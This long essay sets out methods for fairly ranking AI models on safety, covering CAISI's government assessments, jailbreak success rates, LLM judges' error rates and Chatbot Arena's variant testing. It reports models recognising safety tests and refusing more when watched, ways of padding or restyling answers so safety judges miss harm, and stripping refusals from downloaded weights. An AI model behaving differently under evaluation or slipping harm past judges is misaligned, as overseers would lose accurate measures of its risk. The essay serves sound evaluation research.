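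Even a harmless-looking system prompt can change a model's scores. For the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a short system prompt from the Chinese developer Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. Evaluators should also record the language of the requests. CAISI found another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

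Giving every model the same settings may not always be appropriate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's answers in the same way, but to let the purpose of the test decide how far to standardise prompts and settings. Its guidance doesn't cover safeguard testing, though the distinction is useful there. Identical settings isolate differences between models, while each developer's recommended settings test its product as it is meant to be used, much as a drug trial should give the rival drug at its proper dose. But a developer could recommend settings so strict that no customer would use them. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only settings that the developer already recommends to the public, and by testing the defaults as well.

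The choice of version can decide a ranking even when these settings are the same. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the replayed attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so a rival that scored between them would beat Google's older model and lose to its newer one. The simplest fix is to set a cut-off date and test the newest model each developer had publicly released by then.

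### What can change during the test

A hosted model can change while the evaluator is testing it. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of requests to Model A in the first week. Its developer notices the attacks in its logs and patches the filters, and the rate falls to 4% in the second week. Model B stays at 15% throughout. With equal numbers of requests each week, Model A's measured rate is 12%, so it ranks as safer than Model B. But 12% describes neither version of Model A, and the version customers had in the first week was less safe than Model B.

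To catch silent updates, the evaluator can send the same 200 check requests to each model at the start, middle and end of the test. The margin of error on a change is about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 20% to 12% would probably show up, but a fall from 20% to 15% might not. The evaluator should also test all the models over the same days, so that no developer has longer to react.

Developers may also block the tester's account. Suppose an attack set has 40 requests about fraud followed by 60 about weapons. Two models each give harmful help on 30% of the fraud requests and 5% of the weapons requests, so each model's rate over the full set is 15%. Model A's developer blocks the account after the fraud requests. Model A scores 30% if the evaluator drops the unsent requests, 12% if the evaluator counts them as failed attacks, and 15% if the evaluator sends them from a new account. The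 12% score fits an attacker who gives up when blocked, and the 15% score fits one who comes back. The 30% score doesn't fit any attacker and results only from sending the fraud requests first. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the requests and decide in advance how to handle a block.

Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

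Two models that would each give harmful help on 20% of real requests can get different scores if one recognises more of the test requests as tests. If Model A recognises 60% of the test requests and refuses all of those it recognises, it will score 8%. If Model B does the same but recognises only 10%, it will score 18%. The list of settings would not explain the gap. The evaluator can make the requests more realistic and count how often each model mentions a test in its reasoning, but the count can be less complete for some models than others. Anyone running downloaded weights can read all of the model's written reasoning, while developers of closed models often show only a summary.

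### The Maverick that Meta entered

Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers, so it measures preference rather than safety. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared there in second place. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released for download, which later ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement said the entry was experimental, but LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please human voters.

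Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena did not guarantee that a listed model matched the one available through the public API. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard, so they had a reason to find fault with it. However, LMArena acknowledged the mismatch, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on their claim alone.

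The same thing could happen in a safety ranking, and might be harder to notice. A developer could submit a version that refuses anything remotely sensitive, then sell a more permissive one under the same name. Evaluators can largely prevent this by using each model through an ordinary paid account that the developer can't connect with the test. If the developer has to supply a model because it isn't out yet, the evaluator should list it separately and rerun some of the requests after release.

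### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact, like-for-like comparisons, because differences in access and each company's deep familiarity with its own models made these hard to do fairly.

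Relaxing the safeguards made sense because the companies wanted to learn how the models themselves tend to behave, and a tester can't see that when a filter blocks the request. But a score from such a test does not show what a customer would get from the finished product, and it could make a developer that relies heavily on filters look worse than one that relies on training. Familiarity also matters because a team that has spent a year testing its own models knows which settings bring out their best and worst behaviour, but has to guess for a rival's.

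The exchange is still a useful precedent, because each company had a motive to find faults in the other's models and published what it found. Combining the two sets of results into one ranking would be a mistake.

### The US government's comparisons

CAISI has been comparing Chinese open-weight models with American ones since 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) has the starkest figures. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

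The assessment of GLM-5.2, from July 2026, describes the set-up in much more detail. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It accessed the American models through APIs. In the safeguard tests, the American models had the same filters that the public gets, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals it had learned in training.

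GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own API might have produced different results, especially on security and safeguards.

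In capability tests, by contrast, CAISI switches off the American models' filters. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did the same. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. This is a fair way to compare capability, but it reveals little about which model would help a criminal most, because the public can't use the American versions that reached step 28.5, whereas Kimi K3's developer planned to let anyone download it within days. Kimi K3 also didn't refuse any of the work.

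Even CAISI's scores for the same model can differ between assessments. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment of that model and 24% in its assessment of Kimi K3. If both scores have a standard error of about 0.9 points, the gap is about twice as large as chance would typically produce. Chance or a change in set-up could explain the gap, but neither document gives a reason.

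The latest assessment in the series covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on August 14, 2026. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A test of the service in August and a test of the weights in September might therefore not have covered quite the same system. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own comparison. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past those of Claude models with their safeguards on. The gap is so large that it is probably real, but Anthropic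 chose the techniques and its own models came out ahead.

The American government also has an interest in these results, because a finding that Chinese models are unsafe would suit both CAISI and the House Homeland Security Committee. NIST has since renamed CAISI, and the page under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that include assessing the systems of "adversaries", protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put "Build the American Alternative" first among its recommendations in a November report on Chinese models.

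There are good reasons not to dismiss CAISI's findings on these grounds. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and published results favorable to GLM-5.2. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance. On those benchmarks, the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. UK AISI separately rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. This matches CAISI's estimate, though the agreement is weaker evidence because Britain is a US ally and the two institutes work together.

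These checks mostly concern how CAISI ran its tests. A government can also influence which results come out and when. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

### Weights or service

CAISI's safeguard tests compared Chinese models without filters with American models that had them. Whether this was fair depends on the question.

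The case for testing a model's bare weights, without filters, is that people who want to misuse the model can get them. Once a developer has released the weights, it can't recall them or make anyone run them behind a filter. On this view, a safety ranking should take into account the decision to release the weights, and a developer that keeps its weights private deserves credit for keeping control of them.

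Defenders of open-weight models can reply that most customers use a service rather than the bare weights. The developer may have added filters to that service, and a business that runs the model itself can add its own. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to restrict GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, a safeguard that a test of the weights alone would not measure. A comparison also has a statistical problem if every Chinese model in it is a bare download and every American one is a filtered service, because readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the developers' country and how much from the filters. Adding an American open-weight model would help to separate the two.

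Both sides have a point, as invented figures show. Here Model A is closed, and anyone can download Model B.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the developer's own service give harmful help? | 15% | 12% | B |
| How often can a misuser get harmful help from the easiest version to abuse? | 15% | 30% | A |
| How often does the model give harmful help with all filters off? | 35% | 30% | B |

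A company choosing a chatbot for its staff needs the first row, and a government worried about cybercrime needs the second. The third is for researchers who study training, and the evaluator can fill it in only if Model A's developer agrees to switch off its filters. A ranking should give each question its own table and order, because an average of the rows wouldn't describe any product that exists.

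Even the second row makes Model B look safer than it is. People can alter downloaded weights to remove a model's refusals (known as abliteration). CAISI did not test any models altered in this way, and describes its results on open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. For a skilled misuser, Model B's rate would be close to 100%, and the risk would depend more on the model's knowledge than on its refusals.

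An evaluator who tests both the service and the weights should change one thing at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on its developer's service, with reasoning on and a filter active, and on another company's servers, with reasoning off and no filter. The comparison shows how much the set-up can matter, but not how much of any difference the filter caused. Two more runs, one changing only the filter and one changing only the reasoning, would have helped if the services allowed them.

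### A completed record and a rule for retesting

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains enough to fill in most of a record sheet for the safeguard tests.

| Item | Record for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Developer and release | Z.ai, June 16, 2026 |
| Exact version | Compressed (FP8) weights from the website Hugging Face; no file fingerprint |
| Test dates | Missing; report dated July 8, 2026 |
| Access route | CAISI's own cloud servers |
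| System prompt | Z.ai's recommendation |
| Reasoning and sampling | Maximum reasoning; Z.ai's recommended temperature, value missing |
| Tools | Simulated email, calendar and documents for hijacking tests; agent software for exploit tasks |
| Account type | None needed |
| Safeguards on | Refusals learned in training; no added filters |
| Blocks or interruptions | None reported |
| Signs that the model recognised a test | Not reported |
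| Check on the set-up | CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published capability scores |

The gaps matter less here than they would for a closed model, because downloaded files stay the same and a fingerprint would identify the version permanently. For the American models, CAISI gives names such as Opus 4.8 and mentions cloud-based APIs, but it doesn't give full identifiers or dates. If Anthropic adjusted a filter that month, readers could not tell from the assessment whether the tests came before or after the change.

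A score should count as current only while every line of its record sheet is still accurate. When a developer announces a new version or a change in safeguards, the evaluator marks the old score with its date and reruns the full test at the next scheduled round. For hosted models, the evaluator also sends the 200 check requests every month and treats a change of more than 7 points as an update, even if the developer has not announced it. Each retest should include fresh adaptive attacks and at least one downloaded model whose files have not changed. If that model's score moves by more than chance would explain, the test itself has changed. All developers have to follow the same schedule, because one that could request a retest after every patch would get more chances than its rivals at a lucky score.

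## Judging whether an attack succeeded

After the attacks have run, evaluators have to decide which answers count as harmful help. A large test produces tens of thousands of answers, so they usually have another AI model judge most of them. That judge will make some mistakes. The order of the ranking probably won't change if the mistakes are equally common for every model, but judges are often much less accurate on some models than on others.

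A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it marks as successes.

### From judge error to score

Suppose attacks really succeed on a share α of requests. The judge marks a fraction TPR of those as successes, plus a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − α. The evaluator should therefore expect a score of

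expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. In their example, half of the attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet one model scores 60% and the other 46%. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. An evaluator who reports only that the judge is 80% accurate on every model has therefore not ruled out a difference in scores between equally safe models.

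Attacks succeed much less often on the leading models, so false positives matter more. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on both Model A and Model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 2% | 2% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 4% |
| Real successes that the judge marks | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Safe answers that the judge marks | 0.98% | 3.92% |
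| Expected score | 2.8% | 5.7% |

Model B looks twice as bad as Model A, although the judge correctly classifies 96% of Model B's answers and 99% of Model A's. With 1,000 requests per model, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.8 percentage points, so chance does not seem to explain it. The false positive rate matters so much because it applies to the 98% of answers that are safe. If the judge's true positive rate on Model B fell from 90% to 70%, the score would change by only 0.4 percentage points.

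Repeated attempts make this worse, because one false positive is enough to count a request as broken. If two models that never give harmful help again have false positive rates of 1% and 4%, and the judge's mistakes are independent, they will score about 10% and 34% after ten attempts per request, and 63% and 98% after 100. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request had the highest success rate of the attacks compared on one model, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several marked answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

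### Correcting the score

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can run the formula backwards:

true rate = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The corrected rate for Model B is (5.72 − 4) / (90 − 4), or 2%, and the rate for Model A is also 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test.

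Unfortunately, the evaluator doesn't know the error rates and has to estimate them from a sample of answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)².

Here *p* is the raw score on *n* requests, *m*₀ is the number of safe answers in the labelled sample and *m*₁ is the number of harmful ones. When successes are rare, α² is tiny, so almost all the extra uncertainty comes from having too few labelled safe answers.

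The table applies this to 1,000 requests per model. It generously assumes that people have also found and labelled 20 harmful answers from each model. The last column shows the result if the evaluator ignored the judge and had people label that many randomly chosen answers instead.

| Safe answers labelled per model | Model A, corrected | Model B, corrected | People's labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
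| 100 | 2% ± 2.5 points | 2% ± 4.7 points | 2% ± 2.7 points |
| 500 | 2% ± 1.5 points | 2% ± 2.6 points | 2% ± 1.2 points |

For Model B, the corrected judge is less precise than the human labels alone. The correction can also produce an impossible rate below zero. This would happen whenever people found six or more false positives in 100 safe answers from Model B, which they would about one time in five.

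Labelling one mixed sample and applying the same error rates to every model saves money, but it can distort the comparison. In this example, the pooled false positive rate would be 2.5%, and the corrected scores would be 0.3% for Model A and 3.7% for Model B. The correction would widen a twofold gap to more than tenfold, even though the models are equally safe.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem in real data, though on a test of knowledge rather than safety. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49. Estimating the error rates separately for each model widened the interval, which then ran from 64 points behind to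 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them, correctly put Gemma ahead but made the gap about three times too large. No formula could have made the comparison reliable, because this judge was nearly useless on Gemma's biology answers.

When successes are rare, having people read every answer the judge marks as a success is easier than any of these corrections. In the example, the judge marks about 28 of Model A's answers and 57 of Model B's, so people would read 85 in total. Once they remove the false positives, each model is left with 18 real successes, or 1.8%. The judge will still have missed about two successes per model, but at these rates, even if it missed far more for one model than for the other, the scores would move by only a few tenths of a percentage point. When attacks succeed often, misses matter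 much more, and people need to read a good sample of the unmarked answers too.

### Why error differs between models

*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, provides some of the clearest evidence that judges err more on some models than others. The researchers scored five models with two judges, Llama Guard (Meta's model for detecting unsafe text) and a small GPT model from OpenAI. People then labelled a sample of each model's answers.

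| Model tested | Score from Llama Guard | Score from GPT judge | Llama Guard's FPR | GPT judge's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 83% | 27% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 48% | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75% | 80% | 0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 63% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 70% | 18% | 13% |

The DeepSeek model ranks last when Llama Guard is the judge and first when GPT is. The human labels suggest that the GPT judge was badly wrong about it. The judge matched those labels on only 13% of the sampled DeepSeek answers, and since it had no false positives among them, it must have missed at least 86% of the harmful ones. The individual false positive rates are rough because these models gave so few safe answers. For Qwen3, the two rates match five and one false positives out of nine safe answers.

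Writing style is one reason for such differences. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels stayed almost exactly the same, but the automated judges' verdicts changed. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. Llama Guard's miss rate hardly changed, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. A model that tends to write flowing prose could therefore look safer than one that tends to write lists. The test included only 50 harmful answers, so the largest effect amounts to a difference of 12 verdicts.

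Judges can also miss harmful content in longer answers. Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to the answers without removing anything harmful, and the longest additions raised the share of harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed from 12% to 94%. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed every harmful answer that had harmless text both before and after it. The researchers designed these additions to fool the judges, so ordinary long answers should have a smaller effect. But a model that surrounds harmful help with warnings and background may still be rated safer than it is.

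Some models also refuse in their own way, which judges can misread. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful help but rarely made this mistake with other models. Partial refusals are the hardest to judge, because reasonable judges can draw the line between refusal and compliance in different places. *MUSE* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 answers. GPT-4o marked 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o marked the answer as full compliance and GPT-5.2 did not. If one model refuses outright and another gives half an answer with caveats, the choice between these judges mostly affects the second model's score.

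Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request can also make the model reply with incoherent text that resembles harmful help. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that counted answers containing only special symbols as successful attacks. Such errors make models whose safeguards produce plain refusals look safer than models that reply with gibberish.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested these changes together on the largest scale. The researchers ran several kinds of attack on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four specialised judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The HarmBench classifier, for example, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

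The title of that paper overstates how bad judges are in ordinary use. To save money, the researchers gave people only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. This selection effect makes the judges look worse than they would on a full set of answers. The result still matters, because a leading model's score consists entirely of answers that a judge has marked as harmful. People found only 1,437 of the 6,642 marked answers harmful, or about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless).

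Disagreement about individual answers doesn't always disrupt a ranking. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a rule-based judge and several AI judges agreed barely more than they would by chance. However, *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword-matching judge with GPT-4o-mini on answers from 79 models. The two judges gave different success rates but ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical orders. That is reassuring for a ranking that separates very weak models from very strong ones, but less so for the top few places, because many models with neighbouring ranks could still swap places.

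### Judges from a contestant's family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of models from the same developer. There is good evidence that judges do this when rating general quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers to ordinary prompts, 9,312 times in all. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's answers because they are better, so the study tested whether those answers did better with a Qwen judge than with the other judges. All four families showed such an advantage, averaging 6.7 percentage points (5.3 to 8.4). Taking human preferences into account did not reduce it.

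*Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their families, but Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

There is much less evidence on safety verdicts. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as safe. The comparison covered only 150 answers in total, and the percentages for Gemini 3 Pro would fit 13 and 9 safe answers out of 50.

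Other results count against self-preference or are inconclusive. The GPT judge in *MultiBreak* gave GPT-4.1-mini the worst score of the five models. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which covers mental health conversations, reports no sign of self-preference because a GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed about equally often on answers from GPT-3.5 (60%) and Gemini 2.5 (62%). This is a weak test because the two rates could also be equal if each judge were lenient toward its own family, which would lower agreement on both sets of answers.

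Researchers have shown that AI judges favor their own outputs when rating general quality, but there is only slight evidence that they do so when judging safety, and none of these studies shows this bias changing the winner of a safety ranking. I would still avoid using a model from a contestant's family as the only judge. A few percentage points of leniency hardly matter when two models score 20% and 60%, but they could decide the order when both score below 5%.

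### Hiding the model's identity

Human judges can have favourites too, and medical researchers have measured how much difference this makes. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. Only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. The trials included 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes required some judgment.

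Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated its effect by 36% on average, with a wide interval of 4% to 57%. This was measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of failure in the two patient groups. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, and misclassifying about 3% of patients was enough to produce the exaggeration in a typical trial. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients on the new treatment, but only 18% fewer among the other patients. The same problem arises when a judge's error rates differ between Model A and Model B.

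Later research suggests a smaller effect. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled comparisons within 83 trials and estimated the exaggeration at 14% (8% to 19%), with moderate certainty. The kind of outcome also matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect when researchers pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but a clear one for subjective outcomes alone.

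Whether an answer gives harmful help is usually subjective. In *CAREBench*, a child-safety benchmark, two parents independently judged answers to the same 30 prompts and agreed 78% of the time (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026). None of the medical studies involved people evaluating AI models, who may care less about the result than a doctor hoping that a treatment works. But hiding a model's name takes almost no effort, and if the true success rate is 2%, misjudging 3% of one model's answers could more than double its measured rate.

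A program can hide which model wrote each answer by removing model names, system prompts and standard filter messages, then mixing the answers from all models in random order. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used a stricter design, in which the judge saw only the answer and marked it three times under differently worded instructions. A panel settled disagreements without seeing the original prompt. In a jailbreak test, however, the judge should normally see the harmful request, because a list of chemicals may be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another. It also seems better to hide the judge's verdicts from the panel, which that study did not do.

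Even without a name, an answer's style can reveal its source. People who use these models every day recognise each model's common phrases and layouts. AI judges may respond to style without identifying the model. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. On average, a judge assigned about twice the probability to each successive piece of text when a model from its own family had written it. Allowing for this predictability reduced the estimated family advantage by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove causation.

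Rewriting every answer in one neutral style would better hide which model wrote it, but the rewriting model might leave out a dangerous detail or refuse. Eiras and colleagues' results also show that the new style would introduce errors of its own. More simply, evaluators can ask human reviewers, after they give their verdicts, to guess which model wrote each answer. If the reviewers guess much better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the evaluator should report that.

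### A procedure for judging

An evaluator could combine these safeguards as follows, choosing the judges and criteria before seeing any scores.

1. **Write the criteria down.** They should settle the cases that cause most disagreement, such as partial help, help with warnings attached, and instructions that would not work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the content was wrong. That is reasonable for studying refusals but less so for estimating real danger. Written criteria may not be enough for an AI judge. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that safety judges mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe after receiving a different definition. The evaluator can test for this by changing the criteria on a few answers and checking that the verdicts change too.

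2. **Use several judges from different developers.** Every judge should mark every model. Excluding Developer A's judge only when marking Model A may look fair, but the models would then face different panels with different error rates. If possible, the judges should come from developers with no model in the ranking. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that a checker from another family usually corrected more of a model's biased answers than one from the same family, though on factual questions rather than safety. The evaluator should publish the order that each judge produces as well as the combined one. Agreement among judges is not proof that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong.

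3. **Have people label answers from each model separately.** Two people who don't know which model wrote an answer read every answer that any judge has marked as a success, plus a random sample of the rest. A third person settles disagreements. The evaluator reports how often the first two disagreed, because no correction can make a score more precise than the definition of harm behind it.

4. **Publish error rates for each model.** Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this too, and note that studies of jailbreaks rarely do it. The evaluator should give each judge's true and false positive rates on each model, the number of labels behind them, and the scores both before and after correction. If correcting the scores changes the order, the evaluator should call the models tied unless the human labels clearly separate them.

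5. **Let every developer appeal on the same terms.** Each gets the same deadline and the same number of appeals, and sees only its own model's marked answers. The people who decide an appeal don't know which developer made it.

Appeals can bias a ranking even if every appeal is decided correctly. Suppose the judge marks 57 of 1,000 answers as successes for each of two models, and 39 of each model's marks are wrong. Developer A appeals all 57 and gets the 39 reversed, while Developer B has no staff available to appeal. Model A's score falls to 1.8% and Model B's stays at 5.7%. To prevent this, whenever an appeal succeeds, the evaluator should recheck answers of the same kind from every model, whether or not its developer appealed. Developers also have no reason to report harmful answers that the judge missed. The evaluator can therefore add to each batch of appeals an equal number of answers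 from the same model that the judge did not mark as successes, so that a review can raise a score as well as lower it.

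## Combining and publishing the scores

Once the answers are marked, someone decides which results to publish and how to use them to rank the models. If they make those decisions after seeing the results, the ranking can be wrong even when every published score was measured honestly.

### Meta's 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million of these votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Between January and March 2025, they also collected 5,864 pairings of anonymous models, asking the models which developer had trained them.

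Many of the models were unreleased versions that developers were testing privately. Meta had 27 of these in the main ranking shortly before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 in a separate image ranking. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A developer saw its own results and could withdraw a version without anyone else learning its score. Singh and colleagues note that after these 27 private tests, Meta made one model public, the Maverick entry that took second place.

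The counts are approximate because they depend on model outputs about the models' own origins. The three months also happened to include the run-up to a Meta launch, so Meta may look more unusual than it was.

Testing many versions helps a developer even if they are all equally good, because each score includes some luck and the developer can keep the luckiest. To estimate the gain, one needs to know what a point on the Arena's scale means. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the gap between their ratings:

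P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

Singh and colleagues write that testing ten variants gained about 100 points in their simulation. That figure seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, because the revised simulation gives about 50 points from 20 variants. Even that smaller gain assumes that the variants differ in quality. For identical variants, the paper's appendix gives the expected gain as σ√(2 ln *N*), where *N* is the number of variants and σ is the standard error of each rating. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, this approximation gives about 18 points, which is a little high. The exact value is closer to 14.

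The study also tested this on the live site. Two identical copies of one of Cohere's models scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points or more, so the gap between the identical copies is what one would expect from chance. That is consistent with the study's argument that a developer can profit from chance, but two pairs of models are too few to measure the size of the effect.

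### Arena's reply

Arena, formerly LMArena, replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink as new visitors voted on the released model.

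*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, adds that the simulation mixed up lucky scores with real differences between models. A developer that tests 20 versions and releases the best may have picked a lucky score, but it may also have picked a better model, and helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

This is a good objection to the larger figures. In one example in the appendix, the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and testing 50 variants produces a gain of about 56 points. The luck in each rating has a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so roughly nine-tenths of that gain would be a real improvement. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone differ by only a few points.

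Arena's reply is weaker on fairness and disclosure. A rival that submits one version is competing with the best of Meta's 27, and visitors to the site can't tell. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first public response didn't address this. People could also have used the discarded scores to see how good Meta's models typically were.

One of the study's two other complaints concerned data on the questions visitors ask, which developers can learn from. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of pairings, compared with a maximum of about 3% for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Arena countered that open models made up 40.9%, which is close to the study's own total of 38.6% when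 the 8.9% it lists separately for fully open-source models is included.

To test whether Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. On a test built from Arena questions, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a version of Llama, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The latter scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. Arena pointed out that the Arena-based test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

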